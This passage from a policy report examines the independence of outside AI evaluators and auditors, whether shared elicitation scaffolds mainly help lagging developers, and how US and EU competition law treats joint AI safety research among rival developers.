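- Freedom to publish: can the evaluator report an unwelcome result, and say who paid for the work, without the client's consent?

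Auditing rules in other professions offer a benchmark for financial independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that these rules typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Small AI evaluators are particularly vulnerable to this threat, and Tech Policy Press describes their financial dependence on the companies they test as an inherent conflict of interest. The mildest response is disclosure. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, proposes that evaluators at least signal potential conflicts when they report results.

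### Scale AI before Meta's investment

Scale AI, a San Francisco company, mainly sold training data to customers including Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it also tested models. Its research arm, the Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab (SEAL), built tests and published leaderboards that ranked rival companies' models.

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The institute and Scale's SEAL lab would develop the tests together, covering areas such as mathematics, reasoning and programming. A developer could volunteer a model, have Scale test it once, and decide whether to share the results with safety institutes around the world.

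Scale AI advertised the arrangement partly as a way for developers to "improve performance before deployment", and it could also sell them data for that purpose. If a model failed 30 of 100 programming tasks of one kind, Scale's data business could supply more exercises of that kind, and SEAL could later test the result. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar conflict of interest at Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron paid Andersen $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, and Andersen audited work it had helped to design. Scale therefore already did poorly on the income test when the institute chose it, although no developer controlled it.

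### Scale AI after Meta's investment

On 12 June 2025 Meta announced that it was investing $14.3 billion in Scale and hiring its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on "superintelligence", as O'Brien (2025) reported. Meta received a 49% stake without voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Wang kept a seat on Scale's board and told staff that a few of them would also move to Meta. Jason Droege took over as interim chief executive.

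Google, Scale's largest customer, soon planned to leave and had already talked to Scale's competitors about taking over the work, Fortune (2025) reported, citing Reuters. OpenAI's finance chief at first indicated that the company would stay. Within a week, however, OpenAI was phasing Scale out, according to a later Fortune (2025) report, which also described concern that Meta might learn about its rivals' AI development.

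Scale said it would remain independent. This assurance has some weight because Meta's shares carry no voting rights, so Meta could not use them to make Scale hand over a customer's files. None of these reports describes a leak, and the reported departures do not prove one.

But customers could not check what Wang and the other departing staff remembered. Someone who knew that Google had ordered thousands of examples of one kind could bring that knowledge to Meta without taking any documents.

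Scale continued to work on evaluation. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which Scale AI (2025) presented as a step towards shared standards. Rival developers also kept reporting scores on its benchmarks. In November 2025 Google published Gemini 3 Pro's score on Humanity's Last Exam, which Scale created with the Center for AI Safety. A month later OpenAI published GPT-5.2's score on SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale had released after Meta's investment. The AISI-led study of inference compute used both benchmarks in 2026.

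This continued use is weak evidence that Google or OpenAI would trust Scale with an unreleased model, because a developer can run the public part of a benchmark on its own computers without sending Scale anything. The ownership test still matters for any questions that Scale keeps private, because a Meta team that saw them could train a model on them.

### Developers' support for Epoch AI and METR

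A developer can also influence an evaluator without owning any of it. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Epoch AI's contract prevented it from disclosing the funding until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, when OpenAI reported a record score on the benchmark. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set held back for testing. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and solutions it could access.

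Epoch AI passed the ownership test, but OpenAI had funded the benchmark on which it held the record score, and for a time Epoch AI was not free to disclose this. Access to the problems and solutions gave OpenAI an advantage even if it kept its promise, because its engineers could compare two scaffolds on hundreds of hard problems and their rivals could not. Holding back some problems was a sensible remedy because it let Epoch AI check whether OpenAI's models did equally well on questions OpenAI had never seen.

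METR has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. In its 2024 study of GPT-4, METR thanked OpenAI for "substantial compute credits" and technical support. Credits can't pay salaries, so they create less dependence than fees would. But METR would need other funding for large tests if a developer withdrew its credits, and it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model elsewhere.

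METR's confidentiality levels require strict separation, at least on paper, but its freedom to publish is more limited, as Anthropic's redactions to the October 2026 assessment showed. SecureBio has tested several OpenAI models for biological risks before release, and has published some of its reports independently of the developer. It follows AEF-1, a standard it helped write with other evaluators. AEF-1 prohibits payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence.

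### The auditors that six companies agreed to hire

These questions became more pressing on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives all the reports. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and that the audits have no completion deadline.

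The auditors' role is not yet clear. Under the accord, they assess whether a company's controls work. According to the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are to "monitor model safety". An auditor could check many controls by reading logs and interviewing staff. Monitoring the safety of each new model could mean eliciting its dangerous abilities, which would require deeper access and reveal far more that a rival would want to know.

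Ownership is the easiest test to apply. Meta owns nearly half of Scale, so Scale could hardly audit Google or OpenAI, and it could not credibly audit Meta. The test is harder to apply to individual shareholdings, because many AI experts own shares in the leading companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct stakes in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

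The income benchmarks would be difficult to meet. An auditor that worked only for the six companies and earned the same from each would get about 17% of its revenue from every client. To reduce each client's share to 10%, it would have to earn 40% of its revenue elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. The auditor should also avoid selling other services to the same client. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessors who design specialised tests for a developer's internal use, and assessors who confirm that a developer's tests are sound. A firm that did both for one company would be reviewing its own work, as Andersen did.

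Keeping audit teams separate requires enough staff as well as rules. An organisation that audited all six companies with a separate team of ten for each would need 60 specialists. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had 21 to 50 staff and that the whole field had a few hundred. Large accounting firms have more people but would need to subcontract the technical work. Even if each company used a different firm, all six firms might hire the same biosecurity specialists, who would then see every company's models.

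Freedom to publish may be the weakest point. The accord's four layers include reports to a company's board but no public report. A neutral auditor would need a contract that lets it publish its conclusions, name its client and disclose any access the client refused. Even then, it might soften its criticism in the hope of being hired again.

Many of the people who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for this work. Their advice on independence is more credible than their general case for auditing, because most of that advice would restrict their own employers.

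### What each remedy can fix

| Remedy | Ownership | Other income | Separation | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls between teams | No help | No help | Good for documents, weaker for ideas | No help |
| Non-profit status | Removes shareholders | Helps only if the money comes from elsewhere | No help | No help |
| Government testers | Removes shareholders | Removes dependence on fees | Still needs firewalls | Depends on agreements and secrecy rules |
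| Several vendors | No help | Can reduce reliance on one client | Each vendor knows less | No help |

Firewalls are the most developed remedy. Charnock and colleagues list accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, and rooms on the developer's premises where evaluators can read documents but not remove them. None of these stops an evaluator from remembering that a notebook tool helped. Splitting the staff into teams that never talk would keep that knowledge within one team, but it would reduce safety. In the earlier example, the team testing B's model might never think of the notebook and so report that the model solved 40 exercises when it could solve 60.

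A better compromise might be to let the evaluator use its improved scaffold on every client's model and tell each client only its own score and the basic test conditions. All the tests would improve, and no developer would receive a method the evaluator developed on a rival's model. Developers would have to refrain from studying the evaluator's prompts, which pass through their servers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies promise not to view, keep or train on such material without the evaluator's consent. An evaluator would have trouble detecting a breach, but a written promise is better than the verbal one made about FrontierMath. The evaluator would also need a client's permission before reusing any scaffold the client had supplied.

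Non-profit status does not guarantee an evaluator's independence from developers. Epoch AI had no shareholders to please when it accepted OpenAI's terms, and a charity whose access depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason to avoid upsetting that developer.

Government testers don't need the developers' fees. AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding at the start of 2026. But governments struggle to match private salaries, and a government may want to use the abilities it is testing for, which could make foreign developers reluctant to hand over a model. An agency that lacks staff may also delegate the work. The US institute's agreement with Scale was a mild case. Brundage and colleagues describe a much worse one in aviation. Boeing came to certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. In internal surveys,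 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

Using several vendors limits the damage when one of them changes hands, as it did for Google and OpenAI in June 2025, but it also means that more organisations hold each developer's secrets. If developers choose among competing auditors, they can favour the most lenient.

Changing who pays would address that last problem more directly. Insurers, which lose money if they underestimate a risk, could hire the auditors, or an independent body could collect an industry-wide levy and assign auditors to companies. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well such schemes work and did not recommend a particular one, but they urged progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. The six companies have agreed to hire their own auditors by the same date.

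## Whether shared methods mainly help developers that are behind

An evaluator that carried a good scaffold from one client to the next would improve every client's test results, but probably not equally. Leading developers may worry that they would give away more than they got back. They would argue that they already get most of the available performance out of their models, while the developers behind them do not, and that good elicitation methods carry over from one company's model to another's. Sharing methods would therefore mostly help the developers that are behind and narrow the gap.

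### Two developers and one method

Suppose developer A's model could score 80 on a set of hacking exercises with perfect elicitation, and A's testers get 72, or 90% of that. Developer B's model could score 70, but B's testers get only 49, or 70%. The companies then share a method that lets each get 92% of its model's possible score.

| | Best possible score | Score before sharing | Score after sharing | Gain |
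|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 80 | 72 | 73.6 | 1.6 |
| Developer B | 70 | 49 | 64.4 | 15.4 |
| A's lead | 10 | 23 | 9.2 | |

More than half of A's lead came from B's poor elicitation. By sharing, A gains 1.6 points and loses 13.8 points of its lead.

This result requires B to be much worse at elicitation than A. If A also got only 70% out of its model, it would start at 56 and gain 17.6 points, more than B, and its lead would grow from 7 to 9.2. The lead after sharing is 9.2 in both cases, because both developers then get 92% out of models that differ by ten points.

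The method must also work on both models. Suppose it has a model review its own answers, and only A's model is good enough to recognise its mistakes. A still gains 1.6 points but B gains nothing, so the lead grows to 24.6. B could lose points if its model changed correct answers to wrong ones.

### How far behind the followers are

The clearest measurements of real leads compare the best closed models with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model's score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, lagged by 177 days. Closed-model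 developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lags longer.

In October, the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests. AISI's earlier comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a lag of four to seven months for two other Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

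The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers can tune their models to public benchmarks.

These figures don't explain why the followers are behind. Poor elicitation could account for part of the cybersecurity lag, since AISI has cautioned that it did not tune open models for its tests. The rest could exist because the models themselves are weaker, which scaffolding would not fix.

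### Whether leaders have less to gain

METR added only a small gain to OpenAI's own work on GPT-4, which supports the idea that leading developers have little left to gain. Results on less familiar tasks suggest the opposite, including GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games and Claude Opus 4.6's improvement in the experiment with the hidden poetry judge. On such tasks, a leading developer may be as far from its model's limit as any other developer.

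There is also little sign that followers elicit badly, at least in programming. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three Chinese models both in simple public scaffolds and in their developers' own coding agents. On DeepSWE, which has 113 programming tasks, the models scored 2.4 to 9.7 points lower in the developers' agents than in the public scaffold. On Terminal-Bench, which has 89 terminal tasks, they scored 1.1 to 5.6 points higher. METR's earlier tests of Claude Code and Codex had similar results. Because a follower can download a decent scaffold for free, it is unlikely to reach only 70% of what its model could do on such tasks. A gap as large as B's is more plausible for biological weapons or week-long network attacks, where no mature public scaffold exists.

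### Whether weaker models gain as much

Xia and colleagues give a formula that separates the two ways a new scaffold changes a score. If a model solved a share p of its tasks before, the change is

Δ = (1 − p) × r − p × q

Here r is the share of earlier failures that the scaffold turns into successes, and q is the share of earlier successes that it turns into failures. Suppose r is 30% and q is 5%. A model that solved 49% of its tasks without the scaffold gains about 12.9 percentage points, while one that solved 72% gains 4.8. The weaker model gains more because it has more failures to fix and fewer successes to lose. But if r is only 5% for the weaker model, its gain falls to 0.1 points. The argument that shared methods mainly help developers that are behind therefore depends on whether r stays high for weaker models.

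Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. They built the automatically improved scaffold that Barbaste and colleagues cite. They tuned it for GPT-5.4 over ten rounds of tests on Terminal-Bench 2, then moved it unchanged to other companies' models. The last column, calculated from their scores, shows how much each model's failures fell.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Gain in points | Fall in failures |
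|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, at the setting used for tuning | 69.7% | 77.0% | 7.3 | 24% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.3 | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% | 10.1 | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 | 8% |

The scaffold helped every model, much as one prompt had helped both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's model gained more points than GPT-5.4, as expected if shared methods mainly help developers that are behind. But Gemini, the weakest model, gained the least, although it had the most failures to fix. Lin and colleagues suggest that models with more room to improve rely more on a scaffold to coordinate their work. This explanation fits DeepSeek's result better than Gemini's.

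With more or less reasoning than the process had tuned for, GPT-5.4 gained only 2.3 points, partly because the scaffold's time limits no longer suited it. A developer that contributes a scaffold may therefore keep some advantage, because it tuned the scaffold to its own model. The gain also depended on the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 solved 75.6% with the new scaffold and 75.2% without it. (Barbaste and colleagues give the new scaffold's score there as 71.9%, but in Lin and colleagues' paper that figure is Codex's score on Terminal-Bench 2.)

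In Starace's experiment, one method suited strong models and hurt a weak one. On the easier questions, GPT-5.5 did best with the scaffold that writes a complete plan before acting, scoring 84.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, did worst with that scaffold, scoring 22.6%, about half its score with its best scaffold. A model that plans badly may do better if it can change course after each step. On the harder questions, Haiku did benefit from the scaffold with a planner, an actor and a rater, though less than Opus did.

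In Xia and colleagues' best-known result, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76.4% on DeepSWE with a scaffold their process had improved, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 74.0%. But Astra used a plain public scaffold, with which DeepSeek's model had already scored 73.2%, so the comparison doesn't show that a good scaffold lets a follower overtake a leader. The researchers also developed the improved scaffold on the DeepSeek model's own runs, so the result doesn't show that a method borrowed from a leader would have had the same effect.

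### Whether elicitation or compute causes the lag

Even perfect elicitation would leave B at 70, because sharing a scaffold does not improve the underlying model. If most real lags come from the models themselves, leading developers have less to fear from sharing methods.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from training compute, techniques shared across the field, and the developer's own know-how. Among the best models, compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance. The top model's training compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared techniques had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

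In their estimate, ten times the training compute adds 0.79 to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Raising B's best possible score from 70 to 80 would add

ln(0.80 / 0.20) − ln(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.54

and so take about 10^(0.54/0.79), or nearly five times, the compute. This is only a rough guide, because results on MMLU-Pro need not hold for hacking exercises.

Developers' know-how mattered much more for small models, where some companies needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same performance. Sharing training techniques could therefore help the makers of small models a great deal. The data predate the agents of 2026, so they can't show how much of today's lag on long tasks comes from poor scaffolds.

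Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether a technique helps companies with little compute more than those with a lot. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. If both sides benefit equally from a technique, the tenfold gap remains. Leaders also copy from others, since they read the academic literature and can study open models. A company that copies a training technique must still run the training, which might take three months while the leader moves on.

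A shared scaffold involves no such delay, because B could run it on its existing model the same day. But the gain is limited by what that model can already do.

Sharing test transcripts could raise that limit. Epoch AI thinks that training on a stronger model's outputs helps followers more than copying techniques does, and guesses that it could make up for having several times less compute. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples, or four billion tokens, to pass on much of its R1 model's reasoning ability to smaller models. Four hundred test runs of ten million tokens each would produce as many tokens, though much of the text would be program output and repetition. If training on A's transcripts raised B's best possible score from 70 to 75, B would reach 69 with the shared method and A's lead would fall to 4.6 points. A leader worried about its position should therefore guard its transcripts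 at least as carefully as its scaffolds.

### When research leaks to a rival

Economists have studied a more general version of this problem, in which one company's research also benefits its competitor. In 1988 Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin published a model of two identical firms that first choose how much research to do and then compete to sell the same product. When research lowers a firm's production cost by one unit, it also lowers its rival's by β units, where β is between 0 and 1.

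When β is below one half, the main effect of a firm's research is to take sales from its rival. Two firms that chose their research together would count that loss and do less. When β is above one half, the research helps the rival on balance. A firm deciding alone ignores this benefit, while firms deciding together count it and do more. Each firm's research effort x is

x = (2 − β)D / (K − (2 − β)(1 + β)) if they decide separately

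x = (1 + β)D / (K − (1 + β)²) if they decide together

D is the difference between the highest price any buyer would pay and the initial production cost, and K is larger when research is more expensive. With D = 100 and K = 9, the model gives these results:

| Share of the gain that leaks | Each firm's effort, deciding separately | Each firm's effort, deciding together |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26.3 | 15.9 |
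| 50% | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 80% | 17.5 | 31.3 |
| 100% | 14.3 | 40.0 |

Much of what a company learns about scaffolds for coding agents probably leaks to its rivals. Codex borrows from Claude Code, and Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands, an open-source agent, can read Claude Code's plugin format. If the leak is large, cooperation could increase the effort companies put into scaffolds. A secret training procedure probably leaks less, so cooperation on it might reduce effort.

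However, "cooperation" in this model means that the firms jointly decide how much research to do. A pool that only shares methods would increase the leak but leave each firm to make that decision alone. If the leak rose from 20% to 100%, each firm would cut its effort from 26.3 to 14.3, and its total cost reduction, including gains from the other firm's research, would fall from 31.6 to 28.6. A pool would therefore work better if members committed to a certain amount of research, but participation in the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is voluntary. The model also leaves out any benefit from safer AI, which might persuade a company to contribute more than its profits would justify.

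D'Aspremont and Jacquemin assumed that a firm can use whatever leaks to it. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 and 1990 that a firm needs research skills of its own to recognise, understand and apply other people's results, an ability they called "absorptive capacity". If B's testers could apply only half of A's method, they would reach 81% of what the model could do instead of 92%. B would score 56.7, a gain of 7.7 points, and A would still lead by 16.9.

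Adapting a scaffold seems to take substantial work. When Xia and colleagues tried to improve a scaffold for DeepSeek's model using runs on only 25 or 50 tasks, the model's DeepSWE score fell by 3.2 and 2.4 points respectively, though it rose by 3.2 points when they used 100 tasks. A small developer that made a few quick changes to a borrowed method could therefore get a worse agent than it had before. Epoch AI also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not freed them from doing research. Because B would need skilled researchers to adapt A's methods, it has a reason to keep its own research team even if A shares everything, which would offset some of the fall in effort shown in the table.

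### What leaders would contribute

A leader in A's position would be tempted to contribute methods that its rivals had already copied or that work only on the strongest models. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October 2026 assessment show how seriously one leader takes the risk of helping competitors. Companies have more reason to share useful methods when their models are close in ability and they are good at different kinds of elicitation, because each could gain about as much as it gave.

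But the 15.4 points that B gains are also the amount by which B's safety test underestimates its model. Suppose B's framework requires extra safeguards at a score of 60. B would release its model without them because it measured a score of 49, although someone with a method as good as A's could get 64.4. So the sharing that removes most of A's lead also improves safety the most. B can get the safety benefit without reducing A's lead only if the method is of little use in products, or if an outside evaluator gives B the better score without the method.

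### Developers outside the pool

Suppose a third developer, C, is outside the pool and has a model that could score 60 but scores 42. Before A and B share their method, C trails B by 7 points. Afterwards, it trails B by 22.4 points and A by 31.6. The pool narrows A's lead over B but leaves C further behind both, and competition law may treat the exclusion of non-members as a harm.

The makers of the best open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, are not among the Frontier Model Forum's six members. Amazon, which makes Ergo, is a member, so a pool of shared methods run by the Forum could help it catch up while leaving out the companies whose open models are ahead of its own. Those companies might still get the methods a few months later by studying products that use them.

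The pool could publish its methods instead, which would let C improve both its tests and its products. But publication would also help people who run open-weight models without safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A published method for finding and exploiting software flaws could make such attacks cheaper or more reliable.

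## How competition law judges jointly developed elicitation methods

US courts judge a project between rivals by its effect on competition, and they have no separate test for safety research. A better product usually counts as a benefit, so three developers could probably build a scaffold together lawfully, even if it later went into their coding agents. They would face much greater legal risk if they told one another about unreleased models and launch dates, agreed to delay releases, or shut out a rival that needed the scaffold to compete.

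### Agreements between rivals

The main US law on such agreements is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890. Courts read it as banning only unreasonable restraints of trade, although read literally it bans every contract that restrains trade. They do so because nearly all contracts restrain somebody, as the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). For example, a bakery that promises its whole output to one café can't sell to the café next door.

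Some agreements are so plainly harmful that courts condemn them without studying the industry. Lawyers call these agreements illegal per se. The standard example is price fixing, which companies can't defend by showing that the price was fair.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which means examining their actual effect on competition. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court described the usual steps:

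1. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market, for example by raising prices or lowering quality.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the companies must show that the agreement also benefits competition, perhaps by producing a better or cheaper product.
3. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

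Some courts then weigh any remaining harm against the benefit. Most cases end at the first step because the plaintiff can't show enough harm.

A restriction that would be suspicious on its own can be lawful as part of a useful deal. In a 1711 English case, the seller of a bakery promised not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. The court upheld the promise because few people would buy a bakery if the seller could open another one across the street. In *Competitor Collaborations in the Age of AI*, Naranjo, Satia and Pfeiffer (2026) apply this idea, the ancillary restraints doctrine, to collaborations between competing AI companies. They ask whether each restriction is reasonably necessary for the collaboration's benefits to competition.

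### Why safety did not save the engineers

The 1978 case shows why safety is a weak defence for an agreement that suppresses competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers had a code of ethics that barred its 69,000 members from competing on price. A client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before discussing the fee. If the client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

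The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, inferior work and so endanger the public. The trial judge made no finding on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that none was necessary. The society was in effect arguing that competition itself was harmful, which the Court called a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". An industry that believes it needs protection from competition has to ask Congress for an exemption.

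The ruling left individuals free to put safety first. A client could ignore price, and an engineer could refuse to quote a fee before understanding the job. Likewise, an AI developer may delay its own model because it is worried about hacking. But it would have great difficulty defending an agreement with its rivals to delay all their models on the ground that competition was making them careless. A dangerous AI model might do far more damage than a badly designed bridge, but the size of the danger was not why the engineers lost.

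The Court did not rule out professional rules that help competition, and said the society could ask permission to adopt a narrower guideline against deceptively low bids. AI developers might rely on this reasoning if they agreed to always state the token budget and number of attempts behind a test score, because customers could then compare models more easily.

### Which benefits a court would count

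A joint elicitation project needs a defence only if it restrains competition. If three developers wrote a set of hacking exercises together and each remained free to use them, ignore them or write its own, a plaintiff would struggle to show any harm to competition. The developers would win at that first step, without having to prove that the exercises made anyone safer.

If the case went further, safety could still count as part of a product's quality. A hospital would pay more for a model that was less likely to reveal patient records, so a joint project that reduced such leaks would improve the product. Benefits to people outside the market are harder to count. Better testing might prevent an attack on a town's water supply, but the town may never buy an AI model. A court that followed the 1978 decision would probably give that benefit little or no weight against a loss of competition.

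Overlap with product development can therefore help in court. If a scaffold built to test a model's hacking ability also lets a coding agent complete 70 of 100 tasks instead of 60, a judge would readily recognise the benefit to customers. A method that only tests a model's knowledge of one pathogen has no comparable benefit, although it is also less likely to harm competition. Developers who insisted that their scaffold had no commercial use would be giving up one of their best arguments.

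Purpose still matters as evidence, because courts consider why companies made an agreement when they judge its likely effects. An email calling the project a good way to learn a rival's launch date would hurt the companies' defense. Records showing that engineers needed a particular test result to fix the scaffold would help it. But sincere concern about safety would not excuse an agreement that mainly suppressed competition, nor would a commercial motive make an agreement unlawful if it mainly improved products.

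### The law for joint research

Congress gave research projects some extra protection in a 1984 law. It extended that protection to joint production in the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* and, in 2004, to organisations that develop standards. The definition of a joint venture covers experiments, the development or testing of basic engineering techniques, and the exchange and analysis of research information, so building and testing a scaffold fits easily within it.

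The protection has two parts. First, courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, so they can't treat it as illegal per se. This applies automatically, including under similar state laws. Second, if the venture notifies the government, a successful plaintiff receives only its actual losses, plus interest and legal costs, instead of the three times its losses it would receive in an ordinary antitrust case. A rival that proved a loss of $40 million would therefore receive about $40 million plus interest and costs, instead of $120 million.

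To get this protection, the members must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing a written agreement, giving their names and the project's nature and objectives. Within 30 days, the government publishes a notice that names the members and describes the work in general terms. The notice need not reveal any prompts or code. The limit on damages starts when the notice is published, or after 30 days if the government is late, and covers only claims filed afterwards. The venture must report any change in membership within 90 days.

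Notification does not make a project lawful. The government can still sue to stop it, and the limit on damages covers only conduct within the scope of the notice. Congress also left several activities out of the definition of a joint venture:

- exchanging information about costs, prices, marketing or distribution that the project does not reasonably require
- restricting how members market or provide their products, with some exceptions for what the venture produces or licenses
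- restricting members' other research, unless this is reasonably necessary to stop someone misusing the venture's or its members' proprietary information
- dividing up a market.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in August 2026, argues that notification is of little use for most work on AI security, because researchers who discover an urgent weakness may need to call a rival that day, without waiting for a formal contract. This objection is good for a new jailbreak but weaker for a scaffold that engineers plan to build over six months, because they would probably want a written contract anyway. Its writers had earlier drafted a legislative proposal on the subject through the Law Reform Institute, which supports a pending bill to protect such collaboration, so they had an interest in showing that the existing tools fall short.

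### Asking the government first

Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe their plan, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. According to ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, requests most often concern joint ventures or sharing business information.

A favourable letter would be valuable to a scaffold project, especially if it covered the scaffold's use in products. But it would not bind private plaintiffs or state governments, and the department could change its mind. Just Security points out that the procedure often takes months. A six-month wait might be tolerable for a scaffold the companies expected to use for years, but a letter that arrived that late would be much less useful for a tool designed around one generation of models.

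General guidance is scarce. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which covered research agreements and information exchanges. The guidelines also described "safety zones" where the agencies would not normally challenge a project, including one for research if at least three other independent efforts could produce a close substitute. A group building a scaffold could have counted rival efforts to get a fairly clear idea of whether it qualified.

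The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them unreliable for modern markets, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, by the law firm Wiley. They advised companies to study the statutes and court decisions instead, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, and the FTC acknowledged in its announcement that the withdrawal had left industry without guidance in an important area. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and experts were still asking for guidance in November.

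The withdrawal did not change the law, and the 1984 protections remain in force. It mainly made it harder for companies' lawyers to predict what officials will think. The clearest public statements since then have been cautious. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be an AI giant but did not want companies to break the law on information sharing and collaboration (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). A top US official later said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

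Federal guidance alone would not settle the matter, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring their own cases. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, also by Wiley, lists information sharing among the subjects the attorneys general are pursuing. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a private lawsuit in September 2026 accused the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

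### European rules on joint research

The European Union bans agreements that restrict competition but exempts those whose benefits meet certain conditions. Its research and development exemption, which the European Commission renewed in 2023, automatically covers many joint projects. If the members of a project compete with one another, their combined market share must not exceed 25% when they make the agreement. All members must generally have full access to the final results for further research and commercial use. An agreement does not qualify if it fixes prices or stops members from doing independent research in unrelated fields.

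A group of leading developers might well exceed 25%, depending on how a regulator defined the market. Its project could still be legal, but the members would have to assess the benefits and harms themselves. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors explain how to do this. They also warn against exchanging commercially sensitive information, particularly about future plans.

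The condition on access to results is awkward for developers who want to keep safety methods out of products. A contract that let every member use a scaffold for testing but banned commercial use might not qualify for the automatic exemption. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, has proposed that the US adopt a 25% safe harbour for research modelled on the European one.

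### Three developers build a scaffold

Suppose developers A, B and C decide to build a scaffold for testing how well their models can hack. Each lends four engineers for six months. Together the three companies make 60% of coding agent sales. A fourth developer, D, makes 15%, and smaller companies make the rest. The new scaffold raises a typical model's score on 100 hacking exercises from 40 to 60. It would also improve a coding agent.

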